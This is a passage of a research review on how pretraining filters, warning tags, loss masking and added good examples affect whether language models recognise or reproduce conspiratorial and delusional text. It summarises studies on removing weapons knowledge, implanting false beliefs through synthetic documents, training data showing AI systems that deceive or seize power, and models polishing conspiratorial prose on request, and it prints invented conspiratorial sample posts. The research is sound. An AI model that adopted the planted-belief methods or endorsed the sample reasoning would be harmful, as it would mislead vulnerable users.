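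*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) gives some independent support for the first half of this explanation. It reports that models have internal signals for whether they can recall facts about a named person or thing. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" signal in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the model refused almost every question, even one about a well-known basketball player. But Google had trained that model to decline questions it could not answer, and the signals concerned names rather than styles of writing.

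Researchers could test this explanation directly by comparing refusals of technical questions, such as how to treat an arterial thrombus, with refusals of plain ones, such as why someone's leg is swollen and hot. If the filtered model's advantage comes from unfamiliar words, it should shrink or disappear on the plain questions. Rathi and Radford do not report such a comparison.

The contrast with toxicity may also be less sharp than it seems. In DeepMind's experiment, a probe detected toxicity nearly as well in the most heavily filtered model as in the unfiltered one. The results from medicine and toxicity differ more clearly after further training, but Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse, whereas Longpre and colleagues trained them to classify.

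Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to filters that target a model's character or its tendency to misbehave. They may be right about reproducing the filtered kind of text, but their own explanation gives a reason to doubt it for recognizing such text, because bad character rarely has its own vocabulary.

### Three sentences a filter might remove

The distinction between unfamiliar words and unfamiliar uses suggests that filtering would affect some conspiratorial and delusional text more than the rest. Here are three invented examples:

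> The cabal timed the chemtrails to the last Q drop, and the sheeple still think it's contrails.

> The company released the test results within a day, which is what you would do if you had written them in advance.

> My sister has started leaving the kitchen light on so that the men across the road can see which room I'm in.

Nobody has tested whether a model can recognize conspiratorial and delusional text after all such text has been filtered out of its pretraining data. The following predictions are therefore inferences from the results on medicine and toxicity.

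The chemtrails sentence most resembles the medical questions. After token removal, "chemtrails" and "Q drop" would be nearly new to the model, and a little further training could probably teach it to flag them. It might also flag the jargon of a video game or a small religion, because it would be responding only to unfamiliar words. A document filter would leave many of these terms in newspaper articles. That could produce the awkward middle position again, but the articles also explain what the terms mean and who uses them, which might help the model recognize such text more than unfamiliarity would.

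The sentence about test results is closer to toxic text. Companies do release test results, and every word in the sentence is common, so a filtered model would have no odd word to notice. The sentence is conspiratorial because it treats prompt disclosure as a sign of fraud, when the writer would surely have found a delay suspicious too. The results of Longpre and colleagues suggest that filtering would make a model worse at recognizing such a sentence, though perhaps not by much.

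The sentence about the kitchen light also uses only common words, and it is probably the hardest of the three. A filtered model might treat it as an ordinary complaint about a sister and suggest buying curtains, much as the medical models treated a cold as a kind of weather. The sentence might also be true or come from a thriller. To recognize a possible delusion, a model has to notice that the writer is the target of the supposed plot and that the motive given for a trivial act is very unlikely. It would also have to distinguish this sentence from the one about test results, because the writers need different replies, and the neurology test gives reason to worry that a filtered model couldn't.

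Loss masking might work better than removal for conspiratorial sentences written in plain words. The developer could leave such a sentence in the text the model reads but exclude it from the training objective. In a debunking article, the model would read the theory but learn to write only the rebuttal, and in a forum thread it would read the frightened post but learn to write only the kind reply. Rathi and Radford warn that masking may let a model form an internal representation of the masked material. That is a drawback for material about weapons, but it could help a model recognize conspiratorial text.

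To build such a filter, a developer would need to decide which tokens are conspiratorial, but no single token in the sentence about test results is. Rathi and Radford offer a partial solution. They trained some token classifiers by giving every token the label of its whole sentence or document, and the resulting filters were only slightly less effective. A developer could therefore ask people to label sentences, which is a more natural task than labeling tokens.

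### Dangerous knowledge

Two larger efforts removed knowledge that could help someone build weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They compiled a list of technical terms related to biological threats. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of those terms, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

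The models trained on the remaining text did no better than chance at judging answers about these threats one at a time. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also withstood further training on about 300 million tokens of the removed material, over ten times as much as the best methods applied after pretraining did.

A list of terms works well for filtering out virology because it is hard to write about virology without technical terms. For conspiratorial or delusional text, a list would catch the sentence about chemtrails but miss the other two.

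*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic. The filter targeted text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It lowered accuracy on a test of related knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering reduced the model's margin over guessing by a third. Scores on general knowledge, science, prose and code did not fall significantly. The results in mathematics were noisier.

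Chen and colleagues compared classifiers on documents written by a language model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions performed best. But when they added it as a second check on the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the trained model's weapons score rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the machine-written test documents. A filter for delusional text that did well on machine-written examples might fail in the same way on real posts, which are likely to be messier and less explicit.

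Both experiments show that a developer can remove a body of facts from a model with little loss of general ability. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to know less about the details of QAnon, for example. Neither experiment tested whether the models could recognize a dangerous question or respond well to it.

### Facts and ways of reasoning

Filtering seems to work less well against tendencies, such as toxicity, than against facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained without toxic and other harmful text. These models did not consistently resist harmful further training better than unfiltered models did. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering gives lasting protection against precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small subset of documents. A model can pick up toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests from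 many sources, because neither requires precise knowledge.

Work on *unlearning*, which tries to remove something from a model after pretraining, also suggests that removing knowledge and removing tendencies are different problems. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A method designed to remove dangerous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, while one designed for toxicity reduced it by 6–24%. In one of the models, the direction for toxicity also changed considerably from layer to layer. These results concern finished models, so they don't show how a pretraining filter would behave.

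A filter could remove most pages that mention the particular facts of a conspiracy theory, such as the date of Q's first post, but the same kind of reasoning is much more widespread. In detective novels, the helpful neighbor often turns out to be the culprit, and political columnists sometimes treat an opponent's denial as an admission. A model could probably learn from such text to treat innocent explanations as suspicious, even if its training data included no conspiracy forums.

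*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the more general question of whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter. It is also unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. If conspiratorial reasoning does get past the filter in novels and columns, filtering would do less to stop a model from reproducing it than the medical results suggest. Filtering would also do less harm to the model's ability to recognize such reasoning, because the model would still have examples to learn from.

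Further training may restore a way of writing faster than it restores facts. Glarou and Jaggi found that their largest document-filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model, and the token-filtered one needed about 230,000. The *Deep Ignorance* models withstood 300 million tokens. The experiments differ in model size, subject, filter and what they measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning how they are usually written, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* tests required particular facts.

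If the same is true of conspiratorial text, a small amount of post-training could teach a filtered model to recognize the style again. A careless developer, or a user with access to the weights, could make the model write in that style again with just as little training.

Filtering also does little to stop a model from using information it receives during a conversation. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions about biological threats along with a scientific abstract that contained the answer, and the models did well. A developer could therefore describe the traits of conspiratorial thinking in a model's instructions to help it recognize such thinking. But a user who believes in a plot will often explain it at length, with names, dates and reasons, and a model that had never read about the plot would then have everything it needed to elaborate on it.

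## Experiments that label, rewrite or outweigh harmful text

Developers can also keep harmful text in the training data and change what a model learns from it. They can attach warnings, rewrite the text, stop the model from learning to produce it, or add enough good examples to outweigh it. In several experiments, models trained in these ways behaved better than models trained on filtered text. None of the experiments targeted conspiratorial or delusional text, and most measured whether models refused harmful requests or avoided toxic language.

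### Safety Pretraining, step by step

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined several of these methods in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They prepared its training text as follows:

1. A language model and a smaller classifier each scored the web documents from 0 (safe) to 5. The researchers used the higher score, because they preferred false alarms to missed harm.
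2. Another language model rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 as educational material, such as podcasts and classroom lectures, that explains why the subject is sensitive.
3. Documents with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant politely refuses, gives a reason and sometimes suggests an alternative.
4. The researchers turned those dialogues into articles about ethics, which they call moral education.
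5. They inserted a warning tag into unsafe passages, at random positions making up 5% of the passage's length. The tag never appears in safe text.

Scoring is error-prone. One model that the researchers tried but did not choose gave a 4 to an article about motorized sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure", because the article opened with a joke about the earth ending in a ball of fire. A scorer that takes jokes literally would probably also misjudge posts about vans and streetlights.

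Rewriting can lose facts or add new ones. One original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewritten version is a conversation about racism between a parent and a child. The part that Maini and colleagues print leaves out the place, the year and the souvenir trade, and adds that the victims were hanging from trees.

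The warning tag is also useful when the finished model writes. In ordinary beam search, a model develops several partial replies at once and keeps the most probable ones. *Safe Beam Search* adds a check. For each possible next token, it calculates how likely the warning tag would be to follow. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities, then keeps the most probable of the rest. Here is an invented example in which a model continues "The van is back because" and keeps one candidate:

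| Next words | Probability of the words | Probability of a warning next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| they want | 0.40 | 0.20 | Discarded |
| the gas | 0.30 | 0.01 | Kept |
| someone | 0.20 | 0.06 | Discarded |
| of | 0.10 | 0.02 | Passes the check but is less probable |

The search compares candidates only with one another, so it discards half of them even when all are harmless and would still keep one if they all endorsed the plot.

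### What filtering, rewriting and tagging contributed

Maini and colleagues measured the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with. Straight after pretraining, the rate was 44% for a standard model and 11% for a safety-pretrained one. Post-training that included refusals brought all the models close to zero. The difference returned when the researchers trained the models a little further on school mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety. They therefore compared their methods after this extra training:

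| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| All of these, plus warning tags | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think that a model trained without unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but a five-point difference between two training runs could be partly chance. The filter was also very strict, removing everything that scored above 0.

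Rewriting lowered the rate by about 10 points compared with filtering alone, and the tags lowered it by another 12 at the end. A model trained with the tags only in post-training had a rate of about 30%. Maini and colleagues conclude that tagging has to start in pretraining. But that model had standard pretraining, so it presumably also lacked the rewritten text and the refusals, which could explain part of the difference.

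None of these methods reduced the models' general ability much. The models averaged 42.8% on nine standard tests when trained on unfiltered text and 42.9% when trained on the rewritten documents, refusals and moral education.

These results carry over only partly to conspiratorial and delusional text. The white van post contains no harmful request, so a model could refuse every request in these tests and still agree with the person who wrote the post. The refusal dialogues might also teach a model to refuse to help that person. Maini and colleagues did not test whether their models could label harmful text. The probability of the warning tag after a user's message would be a natural measure of recognition.

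### Scores and sentences as labels

Prabhumoye and colleagues tried labels two years earlier, alongside their filter. Their MEDA method puts "toxicity: 0.5" before text that Perspective API scores at 0.5 or above, and "toxicity: 0.1" before text that scores below 0.1. Their INST method uses a sentence instead, such as "This is a non-toxic post." Text with scores in between gets no label. To generate text with the trained model, the developer puts the non-toxic label before the prompt.

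With that label in the prompt, INST reduced the chance of a toxic continuation by 61% on average, compared with 17% for the filter. Most of INST's improvement disappeared without the label. Anyone who can edit the prompt can also use the toxic label to get toxic text, so a label for conspiratorial text would give users an easy way to request it.

INST models also detected offensive text better than models trained without labels, by 1.3% on average, but this gain was smaller than that from filtering. At 8.3 billion parameters, INST's gain was 12.7%, slightly larger than that from filtering. Labelling therefore did not harm recognition, but it had no clear advantage over removing and replacing 4% of the text.

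*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* compares both methods with the mixture of 4chan posts and activation steering:

| Method | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| MEDA | 22.0 | 28.3 | 2.71 |
| INST | 19.0 | 30.1 | 2.73 |
| 10% 4chan posts and weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |

The labels roughly halved toxicity on Toxigen but had little effect on Real Toxicity Prompts, where Prabhumoye and colleagues measured a 61% reduction. The two groups calculated toxicity differently and trained their models on different text. If the Harvard researchers labelled only C4, which contains little toxic text, their models had few toxic examples from which to learn what the labels meant.

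The comparison may also be unfair to MEDA. The Harvard researchers describe it as attaching the exact toxicity score, but the original method used only the two fixed values. When Prabhumoye and colleagues tested exact scores on a small model, the chance of toxic output fell by only 7%, compared with 36% for the fixed values. For labeling conspiratorial text, a few broad categories would probably work better than a fine scale.

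### Reading text without learning to write it

A model trained on labelled text still learns to write it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, avoided this by changing what the model learns from each token. For an ordinary token, training increases ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to that token. For a toxic token, they tried two alternatives:

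- *Masking* ignores the model's prediction, as in the experiments of Rathi and Radford on medical text.
- *Unlikelihood* training increases ln(1 − *p*), which makes the token less probable.

In both cases the toxic words stay in the model's input, and the model has to interpret them to predict the harmless words that follow.

Wang and colleagues repeated the last 4 billion tokens of OLMo-1B's pretraining, replacing about 5% of the text with Reddit documents that a toxicity filter had rejected. They then fitted linear probes to each model to detect toxic comments. The probes did better on the models trained with masking or unlikelihood loss than on a model trained normally on the same documents, which also wrote far more toxic text. The original OLMo-1B wrote the least toxic text, but probes on it were the worst at detecting toxic comments.

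Another model, trained only on the harmless sentences from the Reddit documents, became no better at recognizing toxic text. This suggests that the gain came from the toxic sentences and not from Reddit's conversational style. The 4chan experiment lacked this kind of control. Adding more toxic text kept improving the masked models' recognition, up to the largest amount tested (320 million tokens), and made them only slightly more toxic.

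Unlikelihood training made models worse at predicting even harmless Reddit posts, perhaps because they had learned to avoid forum language in general. Masking did not have this effect, so it looks like the safer choice for a model that will talk to people who write like forum users.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues masked the names of fictional authors in short biographies. The resulting model used one of those names in 4% of its answers, compared with 34% for a model trained normally. It still answered 21% of questions about the authors fully correctly, compared with 28% for the normally trained model. A model might likewise learn what a conspiracy theory claims without learning to recite it. But conspiratorial reasoning is harder to mask than a name when it extends over a whole paragraph of individually harmless words.

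All these methods depend on finding the harmful text. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked 975 documents that a classifier had rated as severely harmful. It confirmed 2.7% of the ratings and judged 61% of the documents benign. The classifier's typical mistakes included flagging source code and safety data sheets. A wrong label does less damage than a wrong deletion, because the document stays in the training data, but many wrong labels would make a warning tag almost meaningless.

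### When to start

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the timing of the methods from *Safety Pretraining*, which several of them had helped develop. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model trained on the rewritten text, refusals and tags from the start. Two others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, and a fourth did so throughout.

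The best starting point depended on how the researchers used the model:

| Use of the model | Safest starting point |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, before or after post-training | 20% or 60% |
| Ordinary sampling, after extra training on mathematics | About 20% |
| Safe Beam Search, at any of these stages | 0% |
| Safe Beam Search, against prompts optimized to defeat the model | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. This agrees with the earlier result on filtering, but the two results are not fully independent, because the studies share some researchers and much of their data.

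Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning general language before it learns about safety, but that Safe Beam Search needs a reliable connection between the tag and harmful text, which a model can strengthen throughout pretraining. They have not tested either explanation. Models that started safety training later also trained on fewer rewritten documents and refusals, though safety did not simply rise with the number of these examples.

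Average scores on general tests differed by less than two points, but the gap was larger on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall. The model that started at 0% scored 12.7%, while the model trained only on safe text scored 6.0%. This may be because strict filtering removes many ordinary facts, or because models learn them unusually well from the rewritten documents.

Earlier starts also made linear probes better at separating safe from harmful text, slightly without tags and much more with them. This fits the finding in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that training on more toxic text gives a model a clearer internal concept of toxicity. The 4chan posts in that study had no labels, so labels are evidently not essential, but they seem to make the distinction easier to learn.

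A clearer concept of harmful text did not always make a model safer. With ordinary sampling, the model with the cleanest separation was not the safest, and the 4chan models wrote more toxic text until the researchers steered them. In both experiments, the clearer concept helped most when another method, such as steering or Safe Beam Search, used it. A developer who tags conspiratorial text would therefore also need to decide how the finished model should use the tag.

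### Outweighing bad examples with good ones

Developers can also leave harmful text unchanged and add text that shows better behavior, which is a form of data mixing. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared this approach directly with filtering. They suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from text about AI systems that deceive people or seize power.

The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they used lists of terms to filter out most discussion of AI, including fiction about evil machines such as HAL 9000. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, which they replaced with other text. For two others, they left the data unfiltered and added machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave either badly or well.

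The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions, and counted how often it chose the bad one. They had written the added documents to match only the scenarios based on articles, not the ones based on textbooks.

| Training text | Bad choices, article scenarios | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
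| Unfiltered, plus bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus good examples | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more. The article scenarios are an easy test, since each had about 2,800 matching documents for each kind of behavior. The textbook result is more convincing because the model had to apply what it had learned to new situations.

The advantage remained after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model with added bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one after post-training, which resembles the 4chan result.

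Good examples worked nearly as well when the researchers added them only in the last 1% of training. Without a special prompt, the post-trained model made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added examples throughout. A developer could therefore try this method on an existing model without repeating pretraining. Average scores on general tests fell by 2 to 4 points, and the researchers could not afford to repeat their runs to see how much the scores vary by chance.

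Many of the added documents show an AI system considering the bad action before choosing the good one. The filtered model was trained on almost no text about such situations. Tice and colleagues suggest that this is one reason the added documents worked better than filtering, though they still think filtering especially harmful material can be useful.

One of the researchers has said the team does not expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI. The main worry was that models would understand AI much less well, and so would be worse at helping with safety research or advising policymakers and the public about the risks. The same concern applies to conspiracy theories, because journalists, moderators and worried relatives need a model that can describe what believers say.

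Good examples may not work as well against conspiratorial text. The added documents described AI systems, and the researchers tested how a model behaves when told that it is an AI. A conspiracy theory is a claim about the world, which a model could accept without its character changing. The experiment is more relevant to how a model answers delusional users. A developer could add stories in which an assistant talks with a frightened person, considers agreeing, and instead responds kindly without endorsing the belief.

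### One paragraph treated in three ways

Consider this invented post:

> The water company flushed the pipes on our street at two in the morning. They say that's when demand is lowest. Of course they do. Then the council voted to renew the contract, nine to nothing. Nine people never agree on anything unless somebody has told them what to think.

With tags at 5% of positions, the post would contain about three warnings:

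> The water company flushed the pipes *(warning)* on our street at two in the morning. They say that's when demand is lowest. Of course they do. Then the council *(warning)* voted to renew the contract, nine to nothing. Nine people never agree on anything unless somebody has told *(warning)* them what to think.

Tagging keeps the writer's voice and the key step in the reasoning, "Of course they do", which turns an innocent explanation into evidence of guilt. But the warning tags are placed at random and don't show which step is wrong. A model might learn to associate them with water companies and council votes, and become wary of people with real complaints about either.

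The model might also come to believe the accusation despite the warnings. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on machine-written documents supporting false claims. The model usually adopted plausible claims and defended them in debate, but its belief in absurd ones, such as a different law of gravity, was fragile. Telling the model after training that it had just been trained on something false reduced its belief only slightly. A council taking orders from a water company is quite plausible, so a model might well believe it. A warning inside the training text could work better than one given afterwards, but a tag that doesn't say what is wrong may not be enough.

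A developer could instead rewrite the post as a debunk:

> Some residents became suspicious when the water company flushed its pipes at night and the council then unanimously renewed the company's contract. Flushing at night disturbs fewer customers, and councils often agree on routine contracts. Neither event is evidence that anyone told the councillors how to vote.

This teaches a model how to answer the suspicion, but it removes "Of course they do." A model trained only on such rewrites might not recognize the original way of thinking in a user's message. The rewriting model also cannot check what happened. If the company had bribed the council, the debunk would replace a true accusation with a confident denial. The results of Slocum and colleagues suggest that a model could easily come to believe a plausible mistake like this.

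The last method leaves the original post in the data and adds others, such as this one:

> I was sure the water company was hiding something when they flushed the pipes at two in the morning. I rang them, and the woman said they do it then because nobody is in the shower. I nearly hung up. Then I tried to think of an answer I would have believed, and I couldn't.

This writer has the same suspicion but notices what is wrong with it, much as the AI systems in the added documents consider a bad action before rejecting it. The model can learn how the two patterns differ. But it also learns to write posts like the original, so the developer still needs post-training or steering to discourage that. If every added story ends with an innocent explanation, the model may learn to reassure everyone, including people whose water really is contaminated. The developer would need to include some stories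 in which the writer checks the suspicion and turns out to be right.

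## How released models handle conspiratorial text

Researchers have tested released models on real conspiratorial text and with people who believe conspiracy theories. The models identify the faults in conspiratorial reasoning moderately well, but many will also polish the same text on request. They can talk people out of a theory or into one, depending on their instructions. These tests cannot show what a pretraining filter would have changed, but they give some idea of what knowledge a model needs to argue well.

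### What GPT-2 picked up from the web

An early test used GPT-2, whose developers had tried to keep offensive and sexually explicit pages out of its training data. In *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation*, Levy, Saxon and Wang (2021) chose 17 topics, such as the moon landing and the Holocaust, and had the model continue neutral openings like "The Earth is". Crowd workers judged whether each continuation affirmed a known conspiracy theory, as "The Earth is flat" does, and the researchers checked the ones the workers flagged. Sentences that called the idea a conspiracy theory did not count.

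The largest version tested, with 762 million parameters, affirmed a theory in nearly 10% of its continuations. The 345-million-parameter version did so about half as often, and the 117-million-parameter version in a little over 1%. The rate generally rose when the researchers lowered the temperature, which makes a model favor its most probable words. Conspiracy theories about UFOs, 9/11, the Holocaust and a few other topics were evidently among the model's likelier continuations.

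Levy and colleagues also examined whether GPT-2 had memorized the theories. A model can copy a sentence from its training data, reword an idea from that data, or invent a theory that nobody has proposed. These are hard to tell apart without the training data, so the researchers searched Google for theories that GPT-2 had written. At lower temperatures, the theories to which the model assigned the highest probability also matched the search results best. This is consistent with memorization, but stock phrases would produce the same pattern because they are easy to predict and common on the web. Finding a match on a web page also doesn't show that the page was in the training data.

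Levy and colleagues proposed keeping conspiracy theories out of training data, adding a large amount of accurate text on the same topics, or using smaller models. They still thought it could be useful for a model to know about the theories, particularly if it has to reply to people who post them. They considered this knowledge harmful when a model cannot recognize a conspiracy theory and writes as if it were true.

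### Naming the traits

Bates and colleagues tested recognition and reproduction with the same material. Their dataset, CONSPIRED, contains 1,974 excerpts from conspiracy articles. Two annotators labelled the excerpts for the six CONSPIR traits, and one of the researchers settled their disagreements. The test excerpts came from articles published between 2020 and 2023 on subjects such as Covid vaccines and the war in Ukraine.

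Models had to name every trait in an excerpt. The researchers also scored whether the models had found the most prominent one. The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all the traits, so rare traits count as much as common ones. Each model's score is from its best setting in the main test.

| | All traits | Most prominent trait |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the commonest trait | 14 | 17 |
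| Small fine-tuned classifier | 39 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 | 61 |
| Human annotators | 62 | 70 |

Llama came closer to the human score when the researchers told it to name at least one trait, scoring 67 on the most prominent trait. The human scores may be slightly too high, since the correct labels came largely from the same annotators. People also agreed only moderately on the traits when a second researcher relabelled 31 excerpts without seeing the first labels.

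Every excerpt in the dataset is conspiratorial, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can distinguish such text from ordinary writing. That skill is more basic and matters most for judging a filter. A model could do well on this test and still mistake a harsh newspaper column for a conspiracy theory.

### Polishing the prose

To test reproduction, Bates and colleagues asked six models to rewrite texts "to sound more journalistic". They used 50 of the excerpts and 50 claims on similar subjects that fact-checkers had found false. They sorted the responses into those that complied, those that refused and changed the subject, and those that expressed doubts but still engaged with the premise. On average, the models complied with 40.3% of the requests for conspiratorial excerpts and 19.7% of those for false claims. These are the compliance rates for four of the models:

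| Model | Conspiratorial excerpts | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 8% |
| Gemini | 42% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 22% |

DeepSeek-R1 showed the sharpest contrast, refusing 48% of the false claims but only 2% of the excerpts. Bates and colleagues conclude that safety training teaches models to reject familiar false claims but not conspiratorial reasoning. When they ran the whole dataset through GPT-4o, it refused 10.3% of the excerpts. Only two traits, nefarious intent and immunity to evidence, were significantly associated with refusal.

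This conclusion may be wrong, because a model can rewrite a text without endorsing it, and people may have good reasons to want a rewrite. In one response that counted as compliance, the model turned a passage accusing officials of tolerating child murder into a report of "growing allegations" and attributed part of it to critics. The rewrite drops the writer's certainty, but "growing" suggests that more and more people are making the accusation, which the original doesn't say.

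The excerpts were also several sentences long, while each false claim was a single sentence. A one-sentence falsehood tends to prompt a correction, but a model may treat a long passage of opinion and sarcasm as an ordinary editing job. Bates and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that length can't explain everything, because Claude refused the two kinds of text at similar rates (44% and 48%). This is only a partial answer, because other models may react to length differently. The fact-checked claims may also have been in the models' pretraining data, perhaps along with the corrections.

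With only 50 texts of each kind, the margin of error for a single model is roughly plus or minus 12 percentage points. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o were about equally good at naming the most prominent trait (57 and 59), but Claude refused 44% of the excerpts and GPT-4o only 6%, so better recognition can't explain why Claude refused more often. Bates and colleagues attribute the difference to Anthropic's training method, which uses written principles to guide the feedback a model receives, but the two models differ in many other ways. Developers would need to do more than preserve recognition, as the experiments with warning tags and steering also suggested.

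### Answering questionnaires

Psychologists measure conspiratorial thinking by asking people how much they agree with general statements, such as that secret organizations influence political decisions. In *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025) had four open-weight models rate 126 such statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree).

The models' answers showed moderate agreement with statements that the truth is hidden from the public (3.8 on average) and that nothing happens by coincidence (3.4). Their answers were neutral or skeptical on statements about secret control of governments and statements expressing mistrust of science, and mostly rejected claims about UFOs and aliens (2.2).

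Corso and colleagues speculate that developers focus on specific, explicit beliefs, both in the training data and in later reinforcement, while a general conspiratorial outlook is harder to target or gets less attention. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, a filter built from a list of known theories would also target specific beliefs better than the general outlook.

But agreeing with some of these statements is hardly conspiratorial. One is that politicians usually hide the true motives for their decisions. People in an earlier survey rated it 4.05 on average on the same scale, and the models rated it 3.9. The models agreed more than people did that seemingly unconnected events are often the result of secret activities, rating this statement 3.8 compared with 2.9. This difference is more worrying because the statement is close to the trait of re-interpreting randomness,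 but it comes from a single question.

It is also unclear whose opinion the scores represent. Corso and colleagues describe their approach as having a model predict how a person would respond, so a model that expects people to be suspicious would give suspicious answers.

A few conspiratorial beliefs in the instructions were enough to raise average agreement with the conspiratorial statements above 4.5, while answers to unrelated control questions hardly changed. Corso and colleagues note that models that follow instructions normally adopt a point of view they are given. They are concerned that the models adopted conspiratorial views without the refusals that other harmful views, such as racism, usually trigger.

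### Talking people out of a theory

A questionnaire reveals little about how a model would talk to someone who believes a conspiracy theory. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) studied this in an experiment with 2,190 Americans, who each described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to persuade them that the theory was wrong. Others talked to the model about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. The conversations lasted three rounds, or about eight minutes.

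Participants rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The debunking conversation lowered confidence by 16.8 points more than the unrelated one in the first of two main experiments and by 12.3 points more in the second, a drop of about 20% from where people started. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment two months later, the effect had not faded. A few participants had named real conspiracies, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, and the model did not significantly reduce belief in those.

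*Science*, which published the study, has since issued an expression of concern. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers learned of inconsistencies in their reporting and problems with the public dataset, then found that they had applied their screening criteria inconsistently. They say that a reanalysis still supports the findings, as Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports. Later experiments by overlapping teams, including those in Rabb, Levontin and colleagues' *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, also found that conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The general result therefore doesn't depend on the 2024 data alone, although independent replications would be more convincing.

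Debunking seems to work because of the evidence the model offers. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 participants. Debunking still worked when the model was brief, when participants knew it was trying to change their minds, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It failed only when the model had to persuade without counterevidence. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that debunking also works when people think they are talking to a human.

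### How much a rebuttal needs to know

If debunking works because of the facts it presents, a filter that removes facts from pretraining data could make a model worse at it. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 Turbo had no web access and relied on what it had learned in training. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of its claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

However, a model can know the facts about an event without knowing the conspiracy theory about it. The participants supplied the theories themselves, and the researchers gave the model each person's reasons before the conversation started. To answer someone who thinks the Pentagon's intact windows disprove the official account of 9/11, a model needs to know about the building and the crash. It could learn about both from engineering reports and journalism, even if it had never read a believer's website. A filter that removed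 only believers' pages might therefore do little damage to a model's ability to debunk the theories, but one that also removed articles refuting them, as HarmFormer might, could do a lot of damage.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a model that lacks the relevant knowledge. The researchers ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The Google Gemini models they used had finished training before these events, so they put a summary of the known facts in the instructions. In the Kirk experiment, they also let the model check facts on the web.

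Debunking lowered participants' confidence in their own theories by 7.0 points relative to the control group after the Trump shooting and by 7.5 points after the Kirk shooting. These effects are about half the size of the one in the 2024 study, but the comparison is rough because the models and theories were different and investigators still knew little about the shootings.

A third group read a list of 15 checked facts instead of talking to a model. The conversations reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list did. Facts evidently helped little unless the model applied them to a person's own reasons for believing. A filtered model could probably still do this if someone gave it the facts, since tailoring an argument doesn't depend on knowing any particular theory.

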